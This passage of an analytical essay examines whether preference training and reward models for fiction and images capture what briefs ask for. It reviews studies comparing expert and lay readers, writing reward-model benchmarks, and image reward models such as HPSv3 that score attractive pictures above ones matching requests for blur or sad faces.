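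The experts reversed their preference after fine-tuning, choosing the fine-tuned model's excerpt 74% of the time on fidelity and 58% on quality. General readers, who already liked the prompted models' prose, liked the fine-tuned model's even more. The gap between the two groups on quality shrank from 30 percentage points to 12. The detector flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned model's excerpts, and clichés no longer explained a measurable part of the experts' choices.

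So the gap between expert and lay readers depends on the text. The two groups disagreed about prose in the models' usual style, but both mostly liked prose that was closer to the author's own. A developer who improved fidelity in this way would not have lost any approval from general readers.

No one voted on the models' writing during this training. The models learned from examples of the work the brief called for. GPT-4o's earlier general training had included preference training, as other chat models' does, but it did not prevent them from learning to produce that work. The experiment can't show whether preference training gave the prompted models their usual style. To test that, expert and lay readers would need to compare the same model's writing from before and after preference training.

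The two parts of the experiment are not perfectly matched, since the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. Which authors were included is unlikely to explain the reversal, because fine-tuning raised the AI excerpts' share of choices on fidelity for 29 of the 30 authors, by a median of 34 percentage points, and on quality for 24 of them, by a median of 13 points. But these shares pool expert and general readers, so they mostly reflect the general readers. There was also only one fine-tuned excerpt per author.

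The expert readers had also written the human excerpts. Nobody judged their own work, but people from a small set of writing programmes may share habits that they recognise and reward in one another's writing. If so, the experts rejected the prompted models partly because their output lacked those habits. However, the experts still chose the fine-tuned models, which suggests that this bias was not the main reason.

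The models are also old. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, and several newer generations have replaced them, so the 27% figure should not be read as the share that experts would give a current model. The test may also miss some faults of generated fiction, because a reader can't see much of a plot in 450 words. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind examined more than 50,000 AI-generated stories and found that they over-explain their themes and favour tidy, single-track plots.

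### Could lay ratings be mere noise?

Someone who trusts experts might attribute the disagreement to carelessness. On this view, lay raters want roughly what experts want, but they read less closely and make more mistakes, so they agree with neither the experts nor one another. The low kappas seem to support this. If this is true, developers can fix preference training cheaply by buying more votes, because random mistakes average out.

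Mistakes made through distraction would pull a group's choices towards 50% but could hardly carry them past it. On quality, the experts chose the prompted models' excerpts 27% of the time. Distracted readers with the same taste might have chosen them 40% or 45% of the time. General readers chose them 57% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 59%, so they must have had a preference of their own for the models' excerpts.

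The objection is stronger for fidelity under prompting. The general readers' 51% is about what guessing would produce, so it can be explained without assuming that they applied a different standard. But with the fine-tuned models, they picked the AI excerpt as more faithful 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the experts. They could evidently perceive some likeness to an author, though perhaps not the differences that the experts noticed in the prompted text.

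The older studies allow a separate check. Unreliable ratings lower the correlation between two panels, and psychologists have a standard correction for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of panel 1 × reliability of panel 2)

Even perfectly reliable panels would have disagreed about the poems almost as much as the real ones did. Correcting for the panels' pooled reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.94 raises the correlation between expert and lay ratings of the poems only from 0.22 to about 0.25. For the stories, with reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.93, the correlation rises from 0.71 to about 0.77.

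Individual students were inconsistent raters. Kaufman and colleagues calculate that a panel of ten students would have had a reliability of only 0.58 on the poems, against 0.80 for ten poets by the same method. On the stories, ten students would have reached 0.53. Since the students were about equally inconsistent on both forms, inconsistency can't explain why their average came close to the experts' on one and not on the other.

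Kaufman and colleagues also regard the students' ratings as meaningful, though not as a valid substitute for expert ratings. The students shared a standard, but it showed only with many raters.

Some of the disagreement among lay readers may also be taste, as with the designers, and only repeated judgements could show how much. The raters in the poem study read every poem twice, sorting it as low, medium or high the first time and giving it a number the second. The published results do not show how consistent the two passes were. Chakrabarty and colleagues report no repeated judgements, so we don't know how much of the disagreement is taste and how much is error.

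Training depends on the preference that remains once votes are pooled. Each prompted pair received 19 lay votes and three expert votes on quality. Pooled, these votes favour the AI excerpts by about 53 to 47, although the experts preferred the human excerpts by nearly three to one. We can use the training formula to estimate how such preferences would affect a model's writing if we assume that the reward model learned only the average preference between two styles, that the starting model used both equally often, and that β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, was 0.2. Training on lay votes alone would then make the AI style about 4.5 times as common as the human style, while training on expert votes alone would make the human style about 160 times as common as the AI style. These figures are illustrative, but the direction doesn't depend on β, and collecting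 more lay votes would only entrench the preference for the AI style.

### What each kind of reader responds to

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to describe lay readers' own standard, if they have one. They used five public datasets containing 1,471 human-written and AI-generated stories, judged by 101 people. Seventy-eight were lay readers, either business students or online workers. Ten were creative writing students, and the other 13 were critics, editors, writing teachers and other literary professionals.

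The researchers measured 17 features of every story, including sentence length, vocabulary, reading difficulty, the variety of its themes and changes in its emotional tone. They then trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, based on how the stories differed on the 17 features. The features that contributed most to the model's predictions became the reader's profile. An algorithm then sorted the 101 profiles into two groups without information about which readers were experts.

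Most of the lay readers were in one group and most of the professionals in the other, with the writing students split between them. Sentence length and complexity, range of vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most to the mainly lay group. The professionals' choices depended more on the variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. A feature's importance doesn't show whether readers liked more or less of it, so Marco and colleagues inferred this from the stories that each group tended to favour. Lay readers seemed to like elaborate sentences that were still easy to read, while professionals seemed to like stories with more varied themes and a less uniformly cheerful tone.

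This resembles the idea that lay readers favour surface polish, and the researchers call the first group "surface-focused readers". The evidence for that label is weaker than it sounds, because the lay and professional readers read different texts. The business students compared film synopses of about 80 words, half written by people who were not professional authors and half by a small language model. They favoured the AI version 58% of the time. In one of the professional datasets, critics compared human-written stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, and favoured the AI version 2% of the time. In another, critics compared synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron with GPT-4's, and favoured GPT-4's 13% of the time. Either the different readers or the different texts could explain these results.

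The same problem affects the profiles. A feature can help predict someone's choices only if the stories that person read differ on it. Two datasets with different kinds of stories may therefore yield different kinds of profiles even if their readers have identical tastes. The writing students are the best evidence against this explanation, since they all worked from the same set of 65 stories and still fell into both groups. But each student rated only 13 stories, which is very few for estimating the weights of 17 features, so chance could have divided them.

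Marco and colleagues' measure of originality is also hard to interpret. They used a language model to measure how predictable each story was, but their formula adds up the predictability of every word without dividing by the number of words, so it reflects a story's length as well as its originality. They found that this measure mattered about equally to both groups, which would be interesting given the evidence that raters reward typical text if the measure did not also depend on length.

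The imitation experiment avoids the main weakness because its experts and general readers judged the same pairs, so it is much better evidence that the groups differ. *The Reader is the Metric* offers a plausible but untested account of how they differ. Researchers could test this account by giving both groups two versions of one story that differ only in, say, sentence complexity or the number of themes.

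### Six stories and 1,682 readers

The most recent large study of lay readers used complete stories. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published it in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Participants rated the story's quality, how engaging it was and how absorbed they became. Each story was labeled as written by a person or by an AI system, and some of the labels were false.

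Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher on quality and 8% higher on engagement. General readers also favored AI writing when they voted on prompted prose, but the participants here read a whole story and had nothing to compare it with. This makes it less likely that the earlier preference came from comparing short excerpts side by side.

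With about 280 readers per story, the study can measure the average response to each of its six stories quite precisely. It is much less informative about AI fiction in general, because one unusually dull human story or one unusually good ChatGPT story could produce a difference of this size, and recruiting more readers would not help. The study also did not compare lay readers with experts or tell readers what brief a story was meant to meet, so it adds to the evidence about general appeal but not about how well the stories met a brief.

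The labels also mattered, as participants rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them, whoever the real author was. Many could not have judged authorship for themselves, since readers could not tell the two kinds of story apart, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). Lay readers in this study thus liked the AI stories but were prejudiced against AI authorship. In a bookshop, the prejudice might cancel out the liking. In preference training, raters usually compare two model outputs, so the prejudice counts equally against both and raters choose based on the text.

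## What reward models for writing favour

During training, a reward model scores text in place of human readers, so its scores shape the trained model's prose more directly than readers' judgements do. Researchers study what a reward model favours by taking pairs of texts that people have already compared and counting how often it scores the preferred text higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

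### Taste among acceptable answers

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of answers to writing briefs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The researchers tried to make the answers in each pair differ only in matters of taste. The pieces range from poems and fantasy stories to eulogies and marketing emails. Two creative-writing instructors drafted the briefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them, and 20 language models answered each one five times. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistency or clear violations of the prompt.

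Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators rated the same text higher and the scores differed by at least one point. The researchers also rejected pairs with large differences in length.

The ordinary reward models in the test, which return only a score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Generative reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Only one of them reached 81.8%, and only in English, but the paper contrasts that figure with the two averages as the result for generative reward models.

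| Reward model | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The other two generative models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and RM-Mistral-7B did about as well without any reasoning. Reasoning didn't help the LLM judges either, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also mentions earlier work in which step-by-step reasoning made verdicts on creative writing less accurate. One reward model can evidently match these annotators fairly well, but the results don't show that reasoning is why.

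The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B look like a copying error. The two models have the same accuracy, to a tenth of a point, in seven of the eight genres, and differ by exactly one point in the eighth (48.0% and 49.0%). Both rows count towards the 52.7% average, which would be 53.5% without one of them and 54.7% without both, so an error here would hardly change the overall finding. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge poetry well.

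At least one model did better than guessing, even though the average accuracy was near 50%. On 1,200 pairs, guessing would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, and RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%. The results for single genres are much less reliable. Nearly every accuracy for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, so the category seems to contain only 11 pairs. Ying and colleagues call the models' swings between genres "catastrophic" and cite AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which would be two pairs out of 11.

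The control for length was also loose. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of that gap, and the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A reward model might have gained a few points by favouring longer texts.

WritingPreferenceBench tests taste among acceptable answers and can't show whether reward models miss the brief, because its filter is supposed to remove texts that fail to meet it. One brief, for example, asks for a graduation speech that tells two specific stories and ends with the name of the pupil giving it. The filter is supposed to remove speeches that leave these out, so the annotators compare only speeches that have them all. A reward model could be excellent at detecting a missing story and still score 50% on the remaining speeches, while another could ignore the brief and score 80%. The separation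 isn't perfect, because annotators were still told to consider whether a text met every explicit constraint and suited its audience. The published accuracies don't separate out the verdicts that depended on this.

A reward model that has learned lay taste well can also disagree often with trained annotators. In the experiment on imitating named authors, general readers and experts preferred opposite excerpts, so a perfect model of the general readers would have agreed with the experts less than half the time.

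Newer judges have not done much better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested eight of them on a sample of the same pairs. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, and the best judge, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, scored 63.9%. Part of the problem is that judges favour a text because of where it appears. Swapping the two texts changed GPT-5.2's verdict on 46% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's on 62%.

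Each such pair contributes one right answer and one wrong one, which pulls the score towards 50% whatever the judge's preferences. Assuming no ties, DeepSeek's overall score of 58.4% implies that it agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the pairs it judged consistently. The same calculation gives only 55% for GPT-5.2, so position bias alone doesn't explain its low score.

### Stories by people and by machines

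*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark that sets reward models a harder task. Each of its 1,133 cases has a premise and four stories, and the reward model must pick the story that people preferred. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing model was GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, with 66.3%. Purpose-built reward models did worse. ArmoRM scored 49.7%, two Skywork models a little over 30%, and QRM-Llama3.1-8B 14.9%.

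A score that far below 25% can't come from guessing. In 509 of the cases, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the other three. A reward model that never chose the human story in those cases and guessed in the others would score about 14%. Xia and colleagues find that existing reward models perform significantly worse on these 509 cases than on the rest, and conclude that the models tend to favour machine-written stories.

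This tendency may be less of an error than it looks, because of how the researchers chose the right answers. They assumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators, who were students of English, only to confirm it. The researchers dropped 91 of the 600 cases because the annotators were unsure about them, and the annotators apparently confirmed all the others. General readers often prefer machine prose when nobody tells them which text is supposed to be better, so it would be surprising if the annotators had really preferred the human story every time.

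The labels in the machine-only cases lean the other way. Four language models scored the stories, and where they broadly agreed, people checked the ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide. One automatic scoring method matched the label in 94% of the machine-only cases and 54% of the cases with a human story. Some of that gap must come from language models agreeing with labels that language models helped produce.

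*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) avoids this difficulty by having people and a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, rate the same stories blind. The study took 100 human stories from a Reddit forum that StoryRMB also used, and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Volunteers rated them from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities such as originality, fluency and surprise.

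People rated the AI and human stories about equally. The average score for overall creativity was 3.27 for the AI stories and 3.16 for the human ones, and the AI stories had a statistically significant lead only on authenticity and elaboration. The judge, a Llama model, scored the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story the maximum of 5 on six of them. None of the AI stories came from a Llama model, so these scores did not just reflect a preference for its own output.

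The judge rated each story's "effectiveness", which included whether it satisfied its prompt, and its "usefulness", which was about whether it was a valid response to the prompt. But the judge's instructions included only the story, not the prompt. It still gave every AI story full marks for effectiveness. It could only rate how well a story met its prompt from the prose, and it rated AI prose more favourably.

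The human ratings are weaker evidence. Each story had only about two ratings, which would hide small differences. Nine in ten of the 115 raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was reading a model's wording. That may have made the human and AI stories seem more alike than they were. But the judge's near-perfect marks for the AI stories do not depend on the human ratings.

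*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour the style of particular language models, as distinct from machine prose in general, and finds that this bias is usually small. On average, sensitivity to the style of particular models accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in how reward models rank responses, and for individual models it accounts for between 4% and 16%.

### Expressions that don't work in context

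Scores for whole stories can't show what a judge noticed. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely and mark individual expressions. Half of the 100 main passages were fiction from *The New Yorker*, and the other half came from two open language models. The writers recorded whether each expression was new and whether it made sense, both on its own and in context. In a smaller follow-up with stronger models, GPT-5 described someone praying in "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is new, but it failed in context.

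The researchers then gave passages to language models and asked them to find the expressions the writers had marked. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's picks that were correct with the share of the writers' marks it found, and has a maximum of 100. Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored 41.3 on new expressions and 13.5 on expressions that failed in context. Random picks scored 9.6 and 2.3.

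Finding the failures comes closer to testing contextual fit than anything in the story benchmarks, because a phrase that is good in itself can still be wrong in its context. But it doesn't yet test whether a text fits its brief. Every sentence of a memorial address could suit the sentences around it while the whole address was too jolly for the family. Still, a judge that can't detect a phrase that is wrong for its paragraph is unlikely to be good at detecting a text that is wrong for its occasion.

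The low score is partly due to disagreement among the writers. Three of them read each main passage, and their published agreement implies that when any of them faulted an expression in context, all three did so only about one time in five. No model could agree with all three when their verdicts differ so much. GPT-5 also beat random picking by a wider ratio on failures than on new expressions, so it had some ability to spot failures.

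Saakyan and colleagues next checked whether GPT-5's counts predicted which of two texts readers preferred. In 450 comparisons by expert writers, the text with more new expressions tended to win, while the number of contextual failures made no detectable difference. In 450 public votes from an online arena, the text with more failures tended to lose. The researchers suggest that experts and the crowd may differ over what counts as a failure. But the estimate for the experts is too imprecise to rule out the value for the crowd, and the two groups read different texts, so the results don't establish a difference between them.

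A more hopeful result is that a reward model trained on professional writers' edits gave higher scores to passages whose expressions the 26 writers thought suited the context.

### Does a liking for typical text make writing predictable?

If reward models favour machine prose, they may have learned the preference from people. Language models often give much the same few answers to an open-ended request, which researchers call mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that raters prefer typical text, and they attribute mode collapse to reward models learning this preference and training then amplifying it.

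Preference training is not the only possible cause of sameness in models' writing. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that this step can leave a model either less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Liu found that variety survived supervised fine-tuning and fell during direct preference optimisation, but Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's fondness for lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after its initial training. A model can learn a cliché like that by copying examples, even if no rater preferred it.

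In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. The model at each stage wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured how predictable each story was by recording the probability that the other family's base model gave to each successive token.

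Training made the writing more predictable, but nearly all of the change came before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token than the base model's, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising. After preference training with direct preference optimisation, the figures were 7.0% and 24.0%, so by this measure that step made the stories slightly less predictable. However, the stories were more predictable to each family's own trained model after preference training than before it, so preference training may have moved the writing towards a house style without making it more predictable to an outside model. Raters could also have influenced supervised fine-tuning indirectly, if its example answers came from models that had already been through preference training.

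The same models then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. If training teaches models to prefer predictable writing, models from later stages should favour the more predictable story more strongly than the base model does. When they were asked which story was better, the best estimate of the change from the base model was under one percentage point for every later-stage model. On the pairs that differed most in predictability, the data are consistent with a shift of at most about five points.

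This is good evidence against one version of the worry, that a model that has learned to write predictably will also reward predictable writing when it judges. It bears less on Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis, which concerns human raters and the reward models fitted to their choices, because Nik Khah and Bahreini prompted general models to judge and did not test a reward model. Their study is also small, with two families of 7-billion-parameter models and ten prompts. Every pair compared stories from two different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for stories from a particular stage.

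The researchers tried to fix this last problem but could not make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability. Making the model's word choices more random produced less predictable stories, but some of them stopped making sense. In one, a character says a river is missing from a map that showed it a few lines earlier. The two researchers read eight pairs blind and judged the more predictable story better in six. Tutone and colleagues' volunteers also rated less predictable stories slightly lower, with the strongest correlation, −0.23, for effectiveness. Some of the apparent bias towards typical text may therefore be a reasonable preference for coherent text. Zhang and colleagues compared equally correct answers, but those answers may still have differed in coherence.

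Nik Khah and Bahreini found a serious fault in the judges that they had not been looking for. When they asked which story was more creative, no trained judge reliably chose a real story over the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All the judges passed the same check when asked which story was better.

### The third premise

Some of what reward models for writing favour seems to be a machine style that people like less. The Llama judge gave human and AI stories very different scores, although readers rated them about equally. The argument against preference training assumes that reward models learn general appeal and little about what fits each brief, so the first of these assumptions needs revising for writing. A writing model trained on such scores might miss the brief and also fail to please lay raters.

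The evidence for the second half is more direct but comes mostly from small models. Nik Khah and Bahreini also paired stories written for a given prompt with intact stories written for a different one. The judges picked the story that answered the prompt as the better one only 50% to 70% of the time. Trained reward models, by contrast, score a response higher under its own prompt than under a random one at least 94% of the time.

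The tests differ as well as the models. Tests that change only the prompt keep the prose constant, so it cannot affect the score, but in tests that compare different stories, a better-written story can win even if it ignores the prompt. The judges' low scores suggest that they gave the prompt little weight when it competed with the prose, which is what critics of preference training fear. Nobody has yet shown the same for a large reward model trained on fiction. *RMGAP* comes closest. Its prompts describe a situation and avoid words like "formal" or "concise", so a reward model must infer which style is suitable. Widely used reward models did so only some of the time.

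Reward models may also be able to learn to judge better whether a story fits its premise. Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and its stronger version scored 75.0% on the StoryRMB benchmark. In 136 of the benchmark's cases, the preferred story stood out mainly for its relevance to the premise. The underlying model, Qwen3-8B, got 48.5% of these right when prompted as a judge. StoryReward got 69.1%, though this was still its weakest category.

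Some of the reward model's training data could hardly have taught it about relevance. About 6,000 pairs consisted of two human-written stories from a Chinese website, with the more widely read one marked as preferred. GPT-4o wrote each premise afterwards from what the two stories had in common, so the premise suited both and the label reflected only popularity. When the researchers replaced these pairs with others, accuracy on the relevance cases rose to 75.0%, while accuracy on the creativity cases fell from 78.8% to 70.4%. The rise in relevance amounts to eight stories and could be chance, but a rise is what one would expect if pairs that reward popularity regardless of the premise teach a model to give the premise less weight.

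## How image reward models treat briefs that ask for unattractive results

It is hard to tell from most briefs whether a reward model takes the brief into account, because the picture that fits better is often also the one people like more. For a holiday advert, the picture with the bluer sea will usually be both the better fit and the more popular. A reward model that ignores the brief can therefore pick the right picture most of the time.

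A brief that asks for blur, harsh light or a sad face removes this overlap, because the picture that fits it is the one with less general appeal. If a rating gives appeal a weight of w and fitness the rest, as in the memorial-poster example, the fitting picture gets the higher rating only if

(1 − w) · (its lead in fitness) > w · (its deficit in appeal)

A reward model that gives the brief enough weight should pick the fitting picture nearly every time. One that can't interpret the brief and chooses at random should be right about half the time, and one that chooses by appeal should be right less often than that.

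### One caption, two prompts, two pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues built a test of this kind in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025). They presented a later version, *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

They began with 300 random captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they randomly drew two to four qualities from a list that includes clarity, brightness, colour, lighting and emotion. The list comes from an earlier reward model, VisionReward, whose developers had described to their raters what counts as bad on each quality. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, worked the "bad" descriptions for the chosen qualities into the caption, so each caption had a plain prompt and an "anti-aesthetic" one. For example, a caption about a pizza became a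 request for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza.

Ten image generators made one picture from each prompt, and reward models scored both pictures in each pair under both prompts, giving four scores per pair. The two scores under the plain prompt show how far the generator departed from conventional good looks. The two under the anti-aesthetic prompt show whether the reward model gives the requested picture a higher score. This test is similar to the one proposed earlier for the memorial posters. The public dataset, weathon's *aas_benchmark*, has 3,300 pairs with all four scores from three of the reward models.

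The same Qwen model also judged which picture better fitted the anti-aesthetic prompt, and the researchers dropped ties. The table gives the share of the remaining pairs in which each scorer agreed with Qwen's choice. Its last column draws on a comparison of preference datasets by the developers of HPSv3, one of the reward models tested.

| Scorer | Picked the fitting picture | Whose choices it learned from |
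|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 96.5% | No preference training |
| CLIP-L | 91.3% | No preference training |
| PickScore | 85.1% | Users |
| HPS | 83.5% | Users |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | Recruited annotators |
| MPS | 70.6% | Recruited annotators |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | Recruited annotators |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | Mostly recruited annotators |

BLIP and CLIP, which are small, older models trained only to match pictures with text, managed the task, so the prompts were not too complicated to follow. HPSv3 uses a newer and larger vision-language model, but it preferred the right picture in only 38.1% of pairs. If it had failed to understand the prompts, it would have scored near 50%.

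Preference training doesn't always do this much damage. Like HPSv2.1, PickScore is a CLIP-type model trained on people's choices, but it picked the picture that fit the brief in 85.1% of pairs. The three versions of HPS did worse with each release.

The last column of the table suggests one reason. PickScore and the first HPS were trained on choices made by users of image generators, and PickScore's users chose between pictures made from prompts they had typed themselves. They knew what they wanted, so they had reason to reject an attractive picture of something else. An annotator who sees a stranger's prompt has less reason to care whether the picture matches it. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters for the HPSv2 data also had instructions to put image quality ahead of the match with the text. But there are only six preference-trained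 models here, and the two trained on users' choices would take the top two places by chance one time in 15. The models also differ in age, design and the pictures they were trained on.

Some of PickScore's 85.1% may also reflect a bias towards gloomy pictures. CLIP-L's accuracy and F1 score together imply that the anti-aesthetic picture was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so a scorer that favoured gloomy pictures would have done well without using the prompts. Experiments on image editing, described below, found that PickScore tends to favour dim light, few details and muted colours.

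### Why HPSv3 might have learned to put appeal first

HPSv3's training data offered little guidance on how to score an image when attractiveness conflicts with the brief. Annotators who had first shown that they could match artists' choices made a single choice between each pair of images, considering aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence together (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025).

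The developers trained only on pairs where these verdicts had an agreement level above 95%. This is a sensible way to remove careless votes, but it probably removes useful ones too. When one picture looks better and the other fits the brief better, careful raters are likely to disagree, and the filter discards the pair. The remaining pairs will mostly be those where the same picture both looks better and fits the brief better.

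The dataset also includes about 58,000 real photographs, which the developers chose from the top 10% of each category by an automatic aesthetic score. A model captioned the photographs, and image generators used the captions as prompts. Captions of beautiful photographs seldom describe ugliness, so an unattractive picture would rarely have been rewarded for these prompts.

These results don't show that HPSv3 ignores prompts. A reward model could score the plain picture six points higher under the plain prompt and only one point higher under the anti-aesthetic prompt. Its scores would have responded strongly to the change of brief, but it would still have picked the wrong picture. The accuracies record only which picture won, so they can't distinguish a reward model that ignores the brief from one that gives it too little weight. Researchers could measure the shift directly from the four scores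 for each pair.

The errors also occur on requests that a client might make. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for a black-and-white men's grooming advert with empty space at the top for a headline. HPSv3 gave a colour picture 10.95 and a black-and-white one 9.28. That is a single case, but *HPSv3++* also reports that HPSv3 can give high scores to off-topic images.

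### Sad faces and blurred photographs

The anti-aesthetic prompts combine several faults, so it is hard to tell which one lowered a reward model's score. For a narrower test, Guo and colleagues had Google's image model Nano Banana generate pictures of happy people and then edit each one to show sadness, anger or fear, changing as little else as possible. They gave the reward models a prompt describing the negative emotion and counted how often the matching picture scored higher than the happy one.

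| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

In one example on Guo and colleagues' poster, HPSv3 scored the happy version of a face at 14.6, the sad one at 12.8, the angry one at 11.4 and the frightened one at 10.6. These scores would mislead an illustrator who needs a picture of a frightened child for a book about air raids.

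One flaw in the test is that the happy picture was always the original and the negative one always an edited copy. If editing left small defects, a reward model might have scored the copy lower because of them. Such defects can't fully explain the results, because HPSv3's accuracy ranged from 19% to 44% across the three emotions even though all of them involved the same kind of editing. A fairer test would also edit sad faces into happy ones.

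Using real photographs avoids doubt about whether a generator carried out an odd request properly. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs that deliberately depart from the usual standards, with features such as painterly blur or ghostly horses. HPSv3 scored a clean image without the requested style 5.90 points higher than the photograph with it. For comparison, its scores for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Under the basic Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.90 points predicts that raters would choose the clean image more than 99% of the time. HPSv3's actual prediction would be less extreme because it attaches an uncertainty to each score.

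The researchers also point to famous paintings, but this evidence is weaker. HPSv3 gave Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, although the prompt named its style, Fauvism, and it gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23. Highly attractive images typically score around 15. About 10,000 artworks from a research collection also scored well below AI-generated images, and some reward models scored them below pictures from early generators such as DALL-E mini. But preference comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 1.73 under one prompt can't be compared with a score of 15 under another. To show a bias against Matisse, the model would have to score a more conventional picture above the painting under the prompt that describes the painting, which is the kind of comparison the photograph test makes.

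### What happens to the generators

A reward model's preferences matter most when a developer uses its scores to train a generator. Guo and colleagues compared several generators with further-trained versions of them. One pair was Flux Dev, a widely used open model, and DanceFlux, the same model after training on HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score for how well the picture matches the text. Another was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a version trained on PickScore.

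In the table, HPSv3 scores both pictures under the plain prompt, so the numbers measure conventional quality. The column for plain pictures is calculated from the other two published figures. The last column shows how often the Qwen judge rated the anti-aesthetic picture as following its prompt better than the generator's plain picture did. Ties count as failures.

| Generator | Plain picture | Anti-aesthetic picture | Gap | Followed the prompt |
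|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 56.0% |
| DanceFlux | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 | 36.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 70.7% |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 68.7% |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 | 99.0% |

Flux Dev followed 168 of the 300 anti-aesthetic prompts and DanceFlux followed 109, a difference far too large to be due to chance. After training, scores rose by 1.7 points for the plain pictures and by 3.7 points for the anti-aesthetic ones, even though the prompts for the latter had asked for unattractive results.

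For Stable Diffusion, the drop from 212 successes to 206 was not statistically significant (p = 0.57), but the scores changed in the same way as Flux's, and that change was significant. The scores could change while the number of successes stayed about the same because the judge counted even a slight advantage as a success. After training on PickScore, the generator still made its pictures somewhat uglier on request, but only about half as much as before.

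HPSv2.1 picked the fitting picture far less often than PickScore did, and the generator trained on HPSv2.1 lost far more of its ability to follow these prompts than the one trained on PickScore. This would make sense if training amplifies whatever the reward model has learned, but the two generators also differ in design and training, so the evidence is only suggestive. None of the ten generators is known to have trained on HPSv3, so its 38.1% can't explain any of their results.

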